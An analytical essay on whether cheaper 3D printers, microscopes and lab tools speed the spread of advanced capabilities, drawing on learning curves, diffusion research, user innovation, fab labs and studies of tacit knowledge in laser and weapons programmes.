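# Cheap 3D printers, electron microscopes and lab robots, and how fast advanced capabilities spread

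## What the tools do, and how the spread of a technology is measured

Around 1990, machines that print solid objects, image surfaces with electrons, position things to a thousandth of a millimetre or dispense liquids automatically belonged to factories, large companies and well-funded laboratories. Small laboratories and hobbyists can now buy or build versions of several of them, although prices have fallen much further for some than for others. People who write about this change often call it democratisation, and expect rare abilities to become common. Whether they are right depends on how much a lower price helps a tool's capabilities spread. It is not obvious whether a fall from $100,000 to $1,000 makes them spread a hundred times more easily.

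### Five tools and their owners around 1990

A filament printer is a 3D printer that builds solid objects from layers of melted plastic thread. Scott and Lisa Crump filed for a patent on the method in 1989, according to a timeline by ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Their company, Stratasys, asked $130,000 for an early model. *Fast, Precise, Safe Prototypes with FDM* (1991), the company's description of the process, presented the machine to manufacturers as a way to make physical models of designs in an ordinary engineering office.

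A scanning electron microscope, or SEM, moves a fine beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come off it. It shows details far too small to see with a light microscope. Universities, hospitals and industrial laboratories owned these microscopes, and many researchers usually shared one.

A precision stage is a small platform that carries a sample, a lens or a cutting tool and moves it by micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) or less. Much of metrology, the science of measurement, depends on such movement. The buyers of these stages were machine-tool makers, chip companies, national standards laboratories and physics departments.

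A liquid handler is a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between containers, work that a technician otherwise does with a hand-held pipette. Drug companies and large testing laboratories had the most reason to buy one because they repeat the same steps thousands of times.

A lithography stepper makes chips by projecting a circuit pattern onto one small area of a silicon wafer, then shifting the wafer and projecting the pattern again. Chip manufacturers and a few large research centres owned steppers, and nobody else had much use for one without the rest of a chip factory.

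The National Science Foundation's *Characteristics of Science and Engineering Instrumentation in Academic Settings* estimated the stock of research instruments costing $20,000 or more at 318 American academic institutions in 1993. Arena's *Total Stock of Academic Research Instruments Tops $6 Billion in 1993* reported that 5,597 of these were microscopy instruments of all kinds, which had cost $547 million, or just under $100,000 each on average. The federal government had paid about half the cost of the instruments in research use. The money was spread unevenly among universities. In 1991 the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that 52% of the heads of physics and astronomy departments outside the top 20 institutions called their instruments inadequate.

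### Price, ownership, adoption and capability

Talk of democratisation runs together four things that can move separately.

The price floor is the lowest price of a new, working instrument of a given kind. The cheapest machine may do much less than the $100,000 machine that people compare it with, so part of an apparent hundredfold fall in price can be a fall in performance.

Total cost of ownership is the purchase price plus installation, service, consumables, training and the operator's time. The National Science Foundation estimated that in 1993 American universities spent about $1.2 billion on buying instruments and over $200 million on maintaining and repairing them. A hypothetical $100,000 instrument that lasts five years and needs $20,000 a year in service, materials and labour costs its owner $200,000 in all. If the purchase price fell by 99%, to $1,000, and nothing else changed,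 the total would fall by only about half, to $101,000.

Adoption concerns who has the tool and how much they use it. Counting owners can understate or overstate adoption. The average university instrument in 1993 had 24.2 users, so far more people had access to one than a list of owners would suggest. But a count of owners also includes people whose cheap printers sit unused.

Capability means being able to produce a result reliably. A transmission electron microscope (TEM) forms its image from electrons that pass through a very thin sample. In advanced TEM work, "a successful experiment involves a very skilled operator and a very good sample," according to a researcher quoted in the National Academies' *Advanced Research Instrumentation and Facilities* (2006). A lab that buys a TEM still needs both. Some of the operator's skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or from one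 another and which written instructions do not fully convey.

### Wright's law, or why some tools get cheap

Prices fall for many reasons, but one regularity recurs across very different products. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, found that the cost of building an aeroplane dropped by a steady proportion each time total output doubled. Economists now call this Wright's law:

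cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, cumulative output is the number of units made so far, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls at each doubling, as 1 − 2^(−b). *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives the rate in Wright's own example as 20%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

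At that rate each doubling leaves 80% of the cost. Ten doublings leave 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. For a machine whose first unit costs $100,000, the curve runs like this:

| Units made so far | Doublings | Cost of the next unit, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $80,000 |
| 10 | 3.3 | $48,000 |
| 100 | 6.6 | $23,000 |
| 1,024 | 10 | $11,000 |
| 1.6 million | 20.6 | $1,000 |

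Each doubling of cumulative production takes far more machines than the early ones did. Stratasys, citing the industry's Wohlers Report 2011, put its shipments since its founding at 15,839 systems. That is nearly fourteen doublings from the first machine, and if the cost fell 20% with each doubling, it would end up below 5% of where it began. To double once more, the company would have had to sell another 15,839 machines. Cutting the cost from $100,000 to $1,000 this way would take something close to a consumer market.

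Wright's law has a respectable record at forecasting costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared it with rival formulas on data for 62 technologies. They used data up to a past date to forecast later costs, then checked the forecasts against the actual costs. Wright's law did best. A simpler rule, that costs fall by a constant percentage every year, did nearly as well because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. This growth pattern makes it hard to tell whether the fall in costs depends on output or on time.

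Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), who tested experience curves on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, point out that economies of scale, cheaper inputs and research spending also lower costs. They add that a lower price can itself raise output by attracting more buyers. It is therefore safer to use a learning rate to describe past costs than to assume that making more of a product will make it cheaper.

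The average cost of a technology can fall faster than the cost of each version of it, as happened with rocket launches. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) calculated from more than 4,400 launches that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025. For each doubling of the total payload, the cost fell by 21.2%, slightly more than the 20.2% they cite for solar modules. Within a single family of rockets, however, it fell by only about 6%. Over the past three decades, the shift of payload to cheaper rockets lowered the average more than learning within a family did. Instruments may behave the same way. The price of "a 3D printer" can fall sharply because a company starts selling a different, simpler machine, while the original kind gets cheaper only slowly.

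A one-off instrument never goes through a doubling of production. A workshop that builds ten copies of a machine goes through little more than three, and the tenth still costs almost half as much as the first. If every customer wants a different version, some of the learning has to start again with each order. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020), a review of energy technologies, links slow cost reduction to complex design and the need to customise. According to a summary from IIT Delhi, very complex designs take a long time to refine because engineers can hardly simulate them or test them in a laboratory. The *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the learning formula only to parts of a plant that a factory could make repeatedly, such as magnet modules. Advanced electron microscopes and lithography steppers are complex, often tailored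 to the buyer, and sell in small numbers. A filament printer is simple and standard, and one design can suit both a school and a workshop.

### How fast technologies spread

A low price does not tell us how many people will take a tool up, or when. The usual picture of adoption is an S-shaped curve. Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) popularised the study of the subject, divided adopters into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The share of people who have adopted rises slowly while only the innovators are interested, then steeply as the majority joins, and levels off when few are left to persuade. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

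share at time t = ceiling / (1 + e^(−(c + s × t)))

The ceiling is the share that eventually adopts, s is the speed of adoption, and c sets the curve's position in time. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn seed among American farmers.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, sorts economists' explanations of the S-curve into two broad groups. In the first, potential users differ in size, skills and prospects, and each adopts when the terms are good enough. In the second, adoption depends on what others do, for instance because people learn from those who already have the technology, so it spreads much like an infection. The difference matters for cheap tools because a price cut does much more to persuade someone waiting for better terms than someone waiting to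 see a neighbour make the tool work.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure the delay between a technology's invention and its adoption across countries. It used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. The working version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put the average at 47 years and the median at 35, and estimated that the delay was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Steamships, motor ships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The acceleration was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

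No one recorded when most technologies arrived in most countries, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from the shape of each technology's usage curve in each country. Use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a curve that is still flattening quickly suggests a recent arrival. This method dated the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. For 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, it gave implausible dates, more than ten years before the technology was invented.

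The spread of a technology can be measured by first use, meaning whether a country has it at all, and by intensity of use, meaning how much of it the country uses. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of technologies no longer fits a logistic curve when the data include intensity. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured both for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two hundred years, the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology at 47% of the Western level.

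Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found a similar split. The average lag was 41 years, and intensity in developing economies was 53% of that in advanced ones. Mobile networks were the striking exception. The fourth generation (4G) reached countries in an average of two years, and its intensity was higher in developing economies than in advanced ones. However, the data for mobile networks show how many people live within coverage, not how much they use the networks.

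These studies don't provide a forecast for microscopes or pipetting robots, because they compare whole countries and mostly cover transport, communications, power and heavy industry. Among the original 15 technologies, the closest to a laboratory instrument is the MRI scanner. The warning about first use still applies, however. The arrival of one working printer in a town, or one SEM in a college, is an early step in the technology's spread and a poor measure of how much anyone accomplishes with it.

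Energy technologies offer the closest thing to a direct test of the opening question. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared the price of a single unit with the time a technology took to go from 1% to 50% of its market. Technologies with cheaper units spread faster, but unit cost explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.22). Cars were an outlier. They are much cheaper than power stations but still spread slowly, because transport systems and the organisation of society had to change along with them. Smaller units also tended to have higher learning rates, so low price and fast learning often occur together. This evidence suggests that a lower price helps a technology spread faster, but the gain in speed is much less than proportional to the drop in price.

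Views differ on how much cheaper workshop and laboratory tools help advanced capabilities spread, and the disagreement is about three questions. The first is how far the real cost has fallen for the same performance, once the buyer counts service, materials and time. The second is how much skill the cheap version still requires, and where its owner can get it. The third is whether access can still be controlled. Around 1990 the price alone kept most people away from these machines, and a government that wanted to know who had a stepper could ask a handful of manufacturers. Control of cheap tools depends on whether a control point remains, meaning a supplier, material, service or device that users need and that someone can monitor or refuse access to.

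## The view that cheap tools spread capability quickly

The optimistic view of cheap tools depends on who does the inventing. If manufacturers do nearly all of it, cheaper machines mainly let hobbyists copy products already on sale. But if users often improve their equipment, lower prices let many more of them try.

### Users as inventors

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, has long argued that users invent a great deal. His explanation in *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) is that a new product requires knowledge of the need, which users have, and knowledge of how to build things, which manufacturers have. Both are often "sticky", his word for information that is hard to move from where it arose. A windsurfer who keeps flying off the board in mid-jump understands the problem better than a board company does. In 1978 the Hawaiian windsurfer Larry Stanley solved it with footstraps,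 and within a day or two others in his group of about ten sailors had them on their boards too.

Users like Stanley often lack a good way to design and test a solution, and cheap tools supply one. Companies used to reserve design and testing resources for a few senior designers, who had engineers and model-makers to build their prototypes. Von Hippel considers this wasteful because nobody can tell beforehand whose knowledge will matter. If the tools are cheap enough for everyone to have, companies don't need to choose who gets them.

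In *Free Innovation* (2017), von Hippel puts the argument as an inequality, adapted from his work with Carliss Baldwin. A project is worth an individual's while if

v > d + c + u + t

Here v is the value of the result to that person, and the costs are d for design, c for communicating with others about the design, u for production, and t for transactions such as patents, contracts and sales. People who give their designs away have no transaction costs. Design software lowers d, the internet lowers c and desktop machines lower u, so more projects pass the test. Manufacturers keep an advantage where thousands of customers want the same thing, because they can spread the design cost over all of them.

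Research equipment fits this account well. According to an essay on BBVA OpenMind, users developed about 80% of the most important innovations in scientific instruments. Von Hippel and a colleague, Riggs, studied two instruments that analyse the chemistry of solid surfaces and found that, on average, scientists' improvements mattered more to science, while manufacturers' improvements mattered more commercially. Manufacturers tended to wait until they could see a market, then worked on convenience and reliability. This is good evidence that users invent, but weaker evidence that low prices let them, since these scientists already had access to specialised instruments.

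*Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers, 2010) reports a telephone survey of 1,173 British adults that measured how common invention is among the general public. Of these, 365 said they had created or modified a product in the past three years. The researchers excluded anything that the person could have bought, had made for work or had not really invented, which left 104 innovators. After weighting the sample to match the population, they estimated that 6.1% of adults had innovated. The average project took 4.8 days and cost £101. One person built a rotating jig for painting arrows, and another fixed a hook to a fishing rod to pull down treetops for trimming.

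British consumers spent an estimated £3.2 billion a year on such projects, counting the value of their time. That is over 1.4 times the £2.2 billion that firms spent on research and development (R&D) for consumer products. The estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval of £1.3 billion to £5.8 billion includes the firms' figure. Similar surveys put household spending at only about a third of firms' spending in the United States and an eighth in Japan. Sichel and von Hippel (2021) estimated in *Household Innovation and R&D* that American household R&D in 2017 was equal to more than 11% of all business-funded R&D.

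These surveys show that many people invent things, but they are weaker evidence that expensive tools were holding them back. Time made up 84% of the cost of the average British project, so free tools and materials would have saved at most a sixth of it. Training seems to matter, since 12.0% of people with a technical education had innovated, compared with 4.7% of everyone else.

Most of the inventions did not spread far either. Only 2% of the British innovators had protected their designs with intellectual property rights, so others were usually free to copy them. Yet as far as the inventors knew, other people had adopted only 17% of the inventions. In Finland, only 23% of innovators who thought their invention would be valuable to many people had tried to tell their peers about it, even though showing it to one person counted as trying. Von Hippel calls this a "diffusion shortfall". People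 who give a design away have to do the work of documenting it, while the benefits go to those who adopt it.

A design can still spread quickly when the need is urgent and most of the work is software. John Costik, a software engineer whose young son has diabetes, used his own code, a $4 cable and an Android phone to send readings from the boy's glucose monitor to the internet. Other engineers saw his tweet about it and joined in. The Facebook group for the resulting system, Nightscout, grew to more than 6,800 members, who still had to buy the monitor from its manufacturer.

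### Fab labs and the "new industrial revolution"

Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, expects users to make products as well as design them. In *How to Make Almost Anything* (2012), he compares fabrication tools with computers. Only institutions could afford mainframes, but departments could share a minicomputer, hobbyists could buy a kit, and eventually most people owned a personal computer. He accepts that factories will always make standard goods more cheaply, but expects people to use personal machines to make things they cannot buy.

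Gershenfeld's equivalent of the minicomputer is the fab lab, a community workshop with a standard set of computer-controlled tools. The first opened in Boston in December 2003 with about $50,000 of equipment, including a laser cutter, a 3D printer and milling machines, and $20,000 of materials. Because the labs share the same core tools, people in one can make what people in another have designed. A project to build wireless network equipment began in Boston. Users of other labs refined the design in Norway, tested it in South Africa and used it in Afghanistan, and by 2012 it was running commercially in Kenya. Gershenfeld writes that none of these places had enough knowledge to do it alone. He also reports that getting machines through customs and supply chains was the hardest part of opening new labs, and a bigger problem than cost or teaching.

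In 2012 Gershenfeld counted more than 100 fab labs and said that the number was doubling about every 18 months. At that pace there would have been about 13,000 by the middle of 2023, when MIT News' *How MIT's fab labs scaled around the world* gave the total as more than 2,500 in 125 countries. The actual growth was still fast, with the number doubling every 2.3 years on average, but it slowed over time. The publisher of Gershenfeld's *Designing Reality* (2017) credited him with a network of over 1,000 labs, and from then on the doubling time was more than four years.

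The number of fab labs has hardly changed since 2023. The Fab Foundation, which supports the network, gave a figure of more than 2,700 in *Celebrating 15 Years of Innovation* (2024), but was quoting both 2,300 and 2,500 ahead of its 2026 conference. An undated page of the network's directory, *What is a Fablab?*, gives only 1,750. Perhaps people who can buy a decent printer for their home no longer need a lab, or perhaps most places able to fund and staff one already have it. Extrapolating from the early doublings is risky. One of Gershenfeld's brothers did so when he told Knowledge at Wharton that digital fabrication might improve a billion-fold over the coming decades, which would take 30 doublings. The number of labs has doubled about eleven times, and it does not measure what the labs can make.

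Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, predicted in *Makers: The New Industrial Revolution* (2012) that manufacturing would change in the way the web had changed publishing. Anyone with an idea would be able to design it on a laptop, make a prototype on a desktop machine and send the file to a factory willing to produce a small batch. He expected many small firms selling specialised goods to grow up alongside mass production, and thought that Western countries could win back manufacturing this way.

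In 2026 Anderson looks right about the tools. Desktop printers are cheap, and online services will cut, mill or print a single part from an uploaded file. Industry has changed much less. Large factories still make most goods, and Chinese companies make most of the cheap printers. Anderson's drone company, 3D Robotics, grew out of an online community of hobbyists but stopped making consumer drones in 2016 after the Chinese manufacturer DJI undercut its prices.

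In 2005, von Hippel thought users could take over most product design in some fields, but that economies of scale would leave production with manufacturers. Custom chip makers and their customers had already divided the work this way. In 2003, the chip makers produced more than $15 billion of semiconductors that customers had designed with the manufacturers' software tools.

### Copying a design for the cost of materials

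Joshua Pearce, an engineer then at Michigan Technological University, argues that once a research group has published its design for a laboratory instrument, anyone can build a copy for the cost of the materials. Copying became practical with Arduino, a cheap circuit board for controlling equipment, and the low-cost 3D printers that came out of RepRap, a project to build a printer that could make many of its own parts.

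For *Economic savings for scientific free and open source technology* (2020), Pearce reviewed 119 articles from *HardwareX*, a journal of open hardware, and a similar collection at the publisher PLOS. Where a device had a commercial equivalent, he calculated

saving = (commercial price − cost of materials) / commercial price

The average saving was 87% overall and 94% for devices that used both Arduino and 3D printing. Pearce's representative case is a portable fluorescence microscope that costs $240 to build and replaces a $1,875 product.

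The formula leaves out the builder's labour. Pearce argues that this labour is often free to the scientist, because students build instruments as part of their training and salaried staff can run a printer between other duties. That may be true of a professor's budget, but somebody still spends the hours. At $50 an hour, 33 hours of buying parts, building and calibrating would use up the saving on the microscope. Labour matters less for expensive instruments. The average device in the review cost under $1,500 in materials, while the average commercial equivalent cost well over $20,000. At the same hourly rate, the difference would pay for about 370 hours of work.

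It is harder to tell whether the copies perform as well as the commercial products. Pearce describes the commercial products as equivalent or inferior, but he took the comparisons from the articles and did not test the devices side by side. Only 37.8% of the devices had a commercial price for comparison. Some pairings are generous, such as a $49 syringe extruder for a desktop printer compared with $200,000 of commercial equipment. That comparison and another at $400,000 make up more than half of the total commercial cost in the review. Pearce also acknowledges that most designers checked that their devices worked but not how long they lasted.

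Even a much smaller saving could change who owns an instrument. Only about a fifth of eligible scientists win a major instrument grant from the National Science Foundation in a given year, and a university that has to share the cost must pay 30% of it. Pearce points out that if an open design costs 30% of the commercial price, every group whose university could have paid its share can afford the device without a grant.

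### Many cheap trials

People also take more risks with a cheap machine. A researcher who books two hours on a shared $100,000 microscope will not drill a hole in it to try out a new sample holder, and the facility's manager would not allow it. The owner of a $100 device risks only $100. Von Hippel describes invention, including that of the skateboard, as a cycle of trial and error in which the inventor builds something, runs it, learns from whatever did not go as predicted, and builds again. When each trial costs less, the inventor can afford more of them.

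A poor instrument can sometimes offer a better chance of success than a good one for the same money. Suppose a trial on the good instrument costs $1,000 and works half the time, while a trial on the cheap one costs $20 and works one time in twenty. If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n trials succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table compares one trial on the good instrument with as many trials on the cheap one as the same money buys.

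| Assumption | One good trial | Cheap trials for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter's time is free | 50% | 92% (50 trials) |
| Each trial also takes $100 of the experimenter's time | 50% | 37% (9 trials) |
| The cheap instrument cannot produce the result at all | 50% | 0% (any number) |

So the advantage can disappear if someone has to be present for the trials, and a machine that ran them unattended could restore it. The experimenter must also be able to recognise a success. If the cheap instrument gave a false positive in one trial out of twenty, fifty trials would produce two or three, and someone would have to check them on a better machine. Cheap trials are most useful when the outcome is obvious, such as whether a printed bracket fits, and much less useful for a faint signal near the limit of what the instrument can detect.

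### After the maker companies closed

Businesses that had grown with the maker movement struggled in the late 2010s. 3D Robotics gave up consumer drones, and the next year TechShop, a chain of membership workshops, closed all its American sites and announced its bankruptcy. Maker Media, which published *Make:* magazine and ran the Maker Faire festivals, laid off its entire staff in June 2019. To sceptics this looked like the end of a fad. Many people had enjoyed the tools, but too few would pay what it cost to provide them.

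Defenders reply that the movement never depended on these companies. In the six national surveys that von Hippel reports, more than 90% of household innovators worked in their unpaid time and did not protect their designs, so a company's failure to make money is weak evidence that people have stopped inventing.

The designs also outlasted the companies. *HardwareX* started publishing in 2017, the year TechShop closed. By Pearce's count, Google Scholar indexed over 1,500 articles mentioning open-source hardware in 2019, the year Maker Media collapsed. *Make:* returned under a new company within weeks of the collapse. The number of fab labs more than doubled between about 2017 and 2023, and student groups such as Hacker Fab now publish designs for chip-making tools.

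This is a good reply for designs, which cost almost nothing to keep online, but it is less convincing for workshops. TechShop's members lost the staff who maintained the machines and taught them to use them, and a downloaded file does not replace the staff's tacit knowledge. The survival of the fab labs does not show that users will pay for a workshop, because the National Science Foundation helped to fund the early ones and Barcelona planned its labs as part of the city's public infrastructure.

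## The view that skill and organisation set the pace

When TechShop closed, its members could buy machines more easily than they could replace the staff who had taught them. Many scholars who study how techniques spread think expertise is usually harder to get than equipment. In the cases they cite, people had money, equipment and written instructions and still struggled to reproduce what others could do. If they are right, cheaper equipment removes only a minor obstacle.

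### Knowing more than we can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he had explained how cyclists keep their balance. A rider who begins to tip over steers towards that side, and for a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and memorising it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off.

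Later writers use the term "tacit knowledge" more broadly. A definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today, includes knowledge that nobody has put into words, even if somebody could. The distinction matters for cheap tools because a designer can add a missing step to the instructions, but nobody can write down a skill such as balance.

### Copying a laser

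The classic study of tacit knowledge in laboratories, *The TEA Set* by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), traced how a new kind of gas laser spread. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five in North America.

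Nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was a considerable literature by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Four of the twelve links Collins mapped between laboratories involved someone moving for a long stay. Go-betweens didn't help unless they had built the laser themselves. Twice, people told Collins they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but no working laser.

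Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what the documents left out. People who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Those working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, and the longer lead would stop the laser from working.

Even the experts did not always know which details mattered. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, was led to believe that the shape had to be very exact, and could not make them. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that if the laboratories had talked to each other, they would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, which was as much as the most expensive version of the equipment cost.

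Rivalry between the universities also slowed the laser's spread. One scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth "but not the whole truth". Collins acknowledged that a new experimental technique was an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge. His study is strong evidence that instructions can be incomplete without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show how often this happens in established fields. It also describes an early way round the problem, which was to buy the laser. Two Canadian firms had begun to manufacture it, and a British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

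### Weapons programmes that had the money

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a country, or even the whole world, can lose a skill of this kind. If weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, their judgement would be lost even though the textbooks survived. Anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would have to do something like reinvent them.

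Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the historical evidence. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb, yet Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American project. Iraq later bought key equipment but still needed time to learn to operate it. Designers at American weapons laboratories insisted that their computer programs did not replace human judgement, and the country had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

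The four years in this comparison do not measure how long the missing skill took to acquire, because both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, which was an enormous industrial task in the war-damaged Soviet Union. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that a programme content with a crude weapon might need much less of this skill.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, places more weight on organisation. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argues that the success of a biological weapons programme depends on intangible factors such as management and how people work together. Secret programmes suffer most because secrecy limits how knowledge spreads inside them. For her 2014 book on the same subject, she interviewed former scientists from the Soviet and American programmes.

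The Soviet government invested heavily, but the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015) reports that the government kept scientists apart for secrecy and that some of them faked results to avoid punishment. American scientists could talk much more freely, but their programme had a low priority, was reorganised several times and had no one to keep researchers and political leaders in touch.

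In a discussion of the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed out that the Soviet programme started 20 years before the American one but had achieved only about as much by the 1960s. It then spent two more decades and enormous resources without reaching its most ambitious goals. In Iraq, the regime replaced experienced scientists with party loyalists. The director of the South African programme was completely free of political control and used that freedom to enrich himself.

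One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, asked what counts as failure, and how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as she described. She defines a weapon as something deliverable and able to cause mass casualties, and both superpowers built weapons that met that definition. Hymans noted that an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people, although she did not count the material involved as a finished weapon. Her evidence is good support for the claim that money and equipment are poor predictors of what a programme will achieve. It is less reassuring about safety, because a badly run programme can still be very dangerous.

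### Armies and economies

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, applies a similar argument to whole armed forces. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* explains the spread of a military innovation by two demands it makes on adopters. These are financial intensity, meaning how much money it takes, and organisational capital, meaning the capacity to change how people train and work.

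Aircraft carriers demand a great deal of money and reorganisation, and most navies that wanted to counter them chose submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but required less reorganisation. Suicide bombing was cheap, yet older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, which Horowitz attributes to their established ways of operating. The last case is the most relevant to cheap tools, but it is also disputed. Horowitz used a group's age to measure its flexibility, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, argued that group size would have been better.

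Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate over the past 150 years. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships to rival Britain's. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny flaw in one, or a poor match between two, can ruin the aircraft. The knowledge of how to avoid such flaws is spread among thousands of people, so stealing the blueprints is not enough. In an interview with Gady (2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, but that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. This difficulty delayed China for decades, but it has since fitted its stealth fighters with its own engines.

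In the same interview, Andrea Gilli accepted that 3D printers might make some components easier to copy, because a digital file records technical details that workers used to carry in their heads. But he said these would not be the most difficult components, and that a printer could not produce a whole engine or radar.

The two were less successful on drones, because a weapon's complexity no longer protects it from imitation once something simpler can do the job. Mauro Gilli said in 2019 that the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away, since reliable drones were hard to develop and needed communications that most countries lacked. That was a reasonable description of the large, expensive drones of the time. But Horowitz and Kahn reported in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (March 2026) that Russia, Ukraine and Iran have each produced between tens of thousands and millions of cheaper drones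 a year since 2022. The United States copied an Iranian design and fielded its version in about 18 months.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that can improve many industries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains most from these technologies by spreading them widely, even if another country invents them. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread new ways of making machinery through more of its economy. Ding credits this to American colleges and technical institutes, which trained many ordinary engineers. His main evidence is three industrial revolutions, and in each it is hard to separate the effect of training from the leading country's other advantages.

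The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, which moves only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Comin and Mestieri found the same gap between first use and intensity of use for older technologies.

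AI software may still spread faster than electric motors did, because most people can reach it through a device they already own. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) reports that image-recognition software raised the number of targets American military analysts could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. But he finds that the resulting air strikes on Iran did not bring strategic success, and that even the most advanced drones in Ukraine need at least one human pilot. He lists eight kinds of barrier, including culture, bureaucracy and testing. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Steckler expects a major war to lower most of these barriers, but thinks factories and training would still take time to change.

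### How much free equipment can help

A simple formula captures the argument. Suppose that equipment accounts for a share s of the total effort needed to produce a result, counting both money and time. The rest goes on learning, organising and doing the work. If equipment becomes k times cheaper and nothing else changes, the effort falls from 1 to (1 − s) + s/k, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

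Even if the equipment is free, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − s). In computer science this is Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it gets faster.

| Equipment's share of total effort | Speed-up if equipment is 100 times cheaper | Speed-up if equipment is free |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
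| 99% | 50 | 100 |

If equipment's share is 30%, making it free makes the whole task only 1.43 times as fast. For von Hippel's British household inventors, whose main input was time, the limit is about 1.19. A hundredfold fall in equipment prices makes a result a hundred times easier to produce only if equipment was the only input.

The share varies by buyer. A $5,000 machine may be a tiny part of the total cost for a company that pays its engineers $100 an hour, but nearly all of it for a student with free evenings and no savings.

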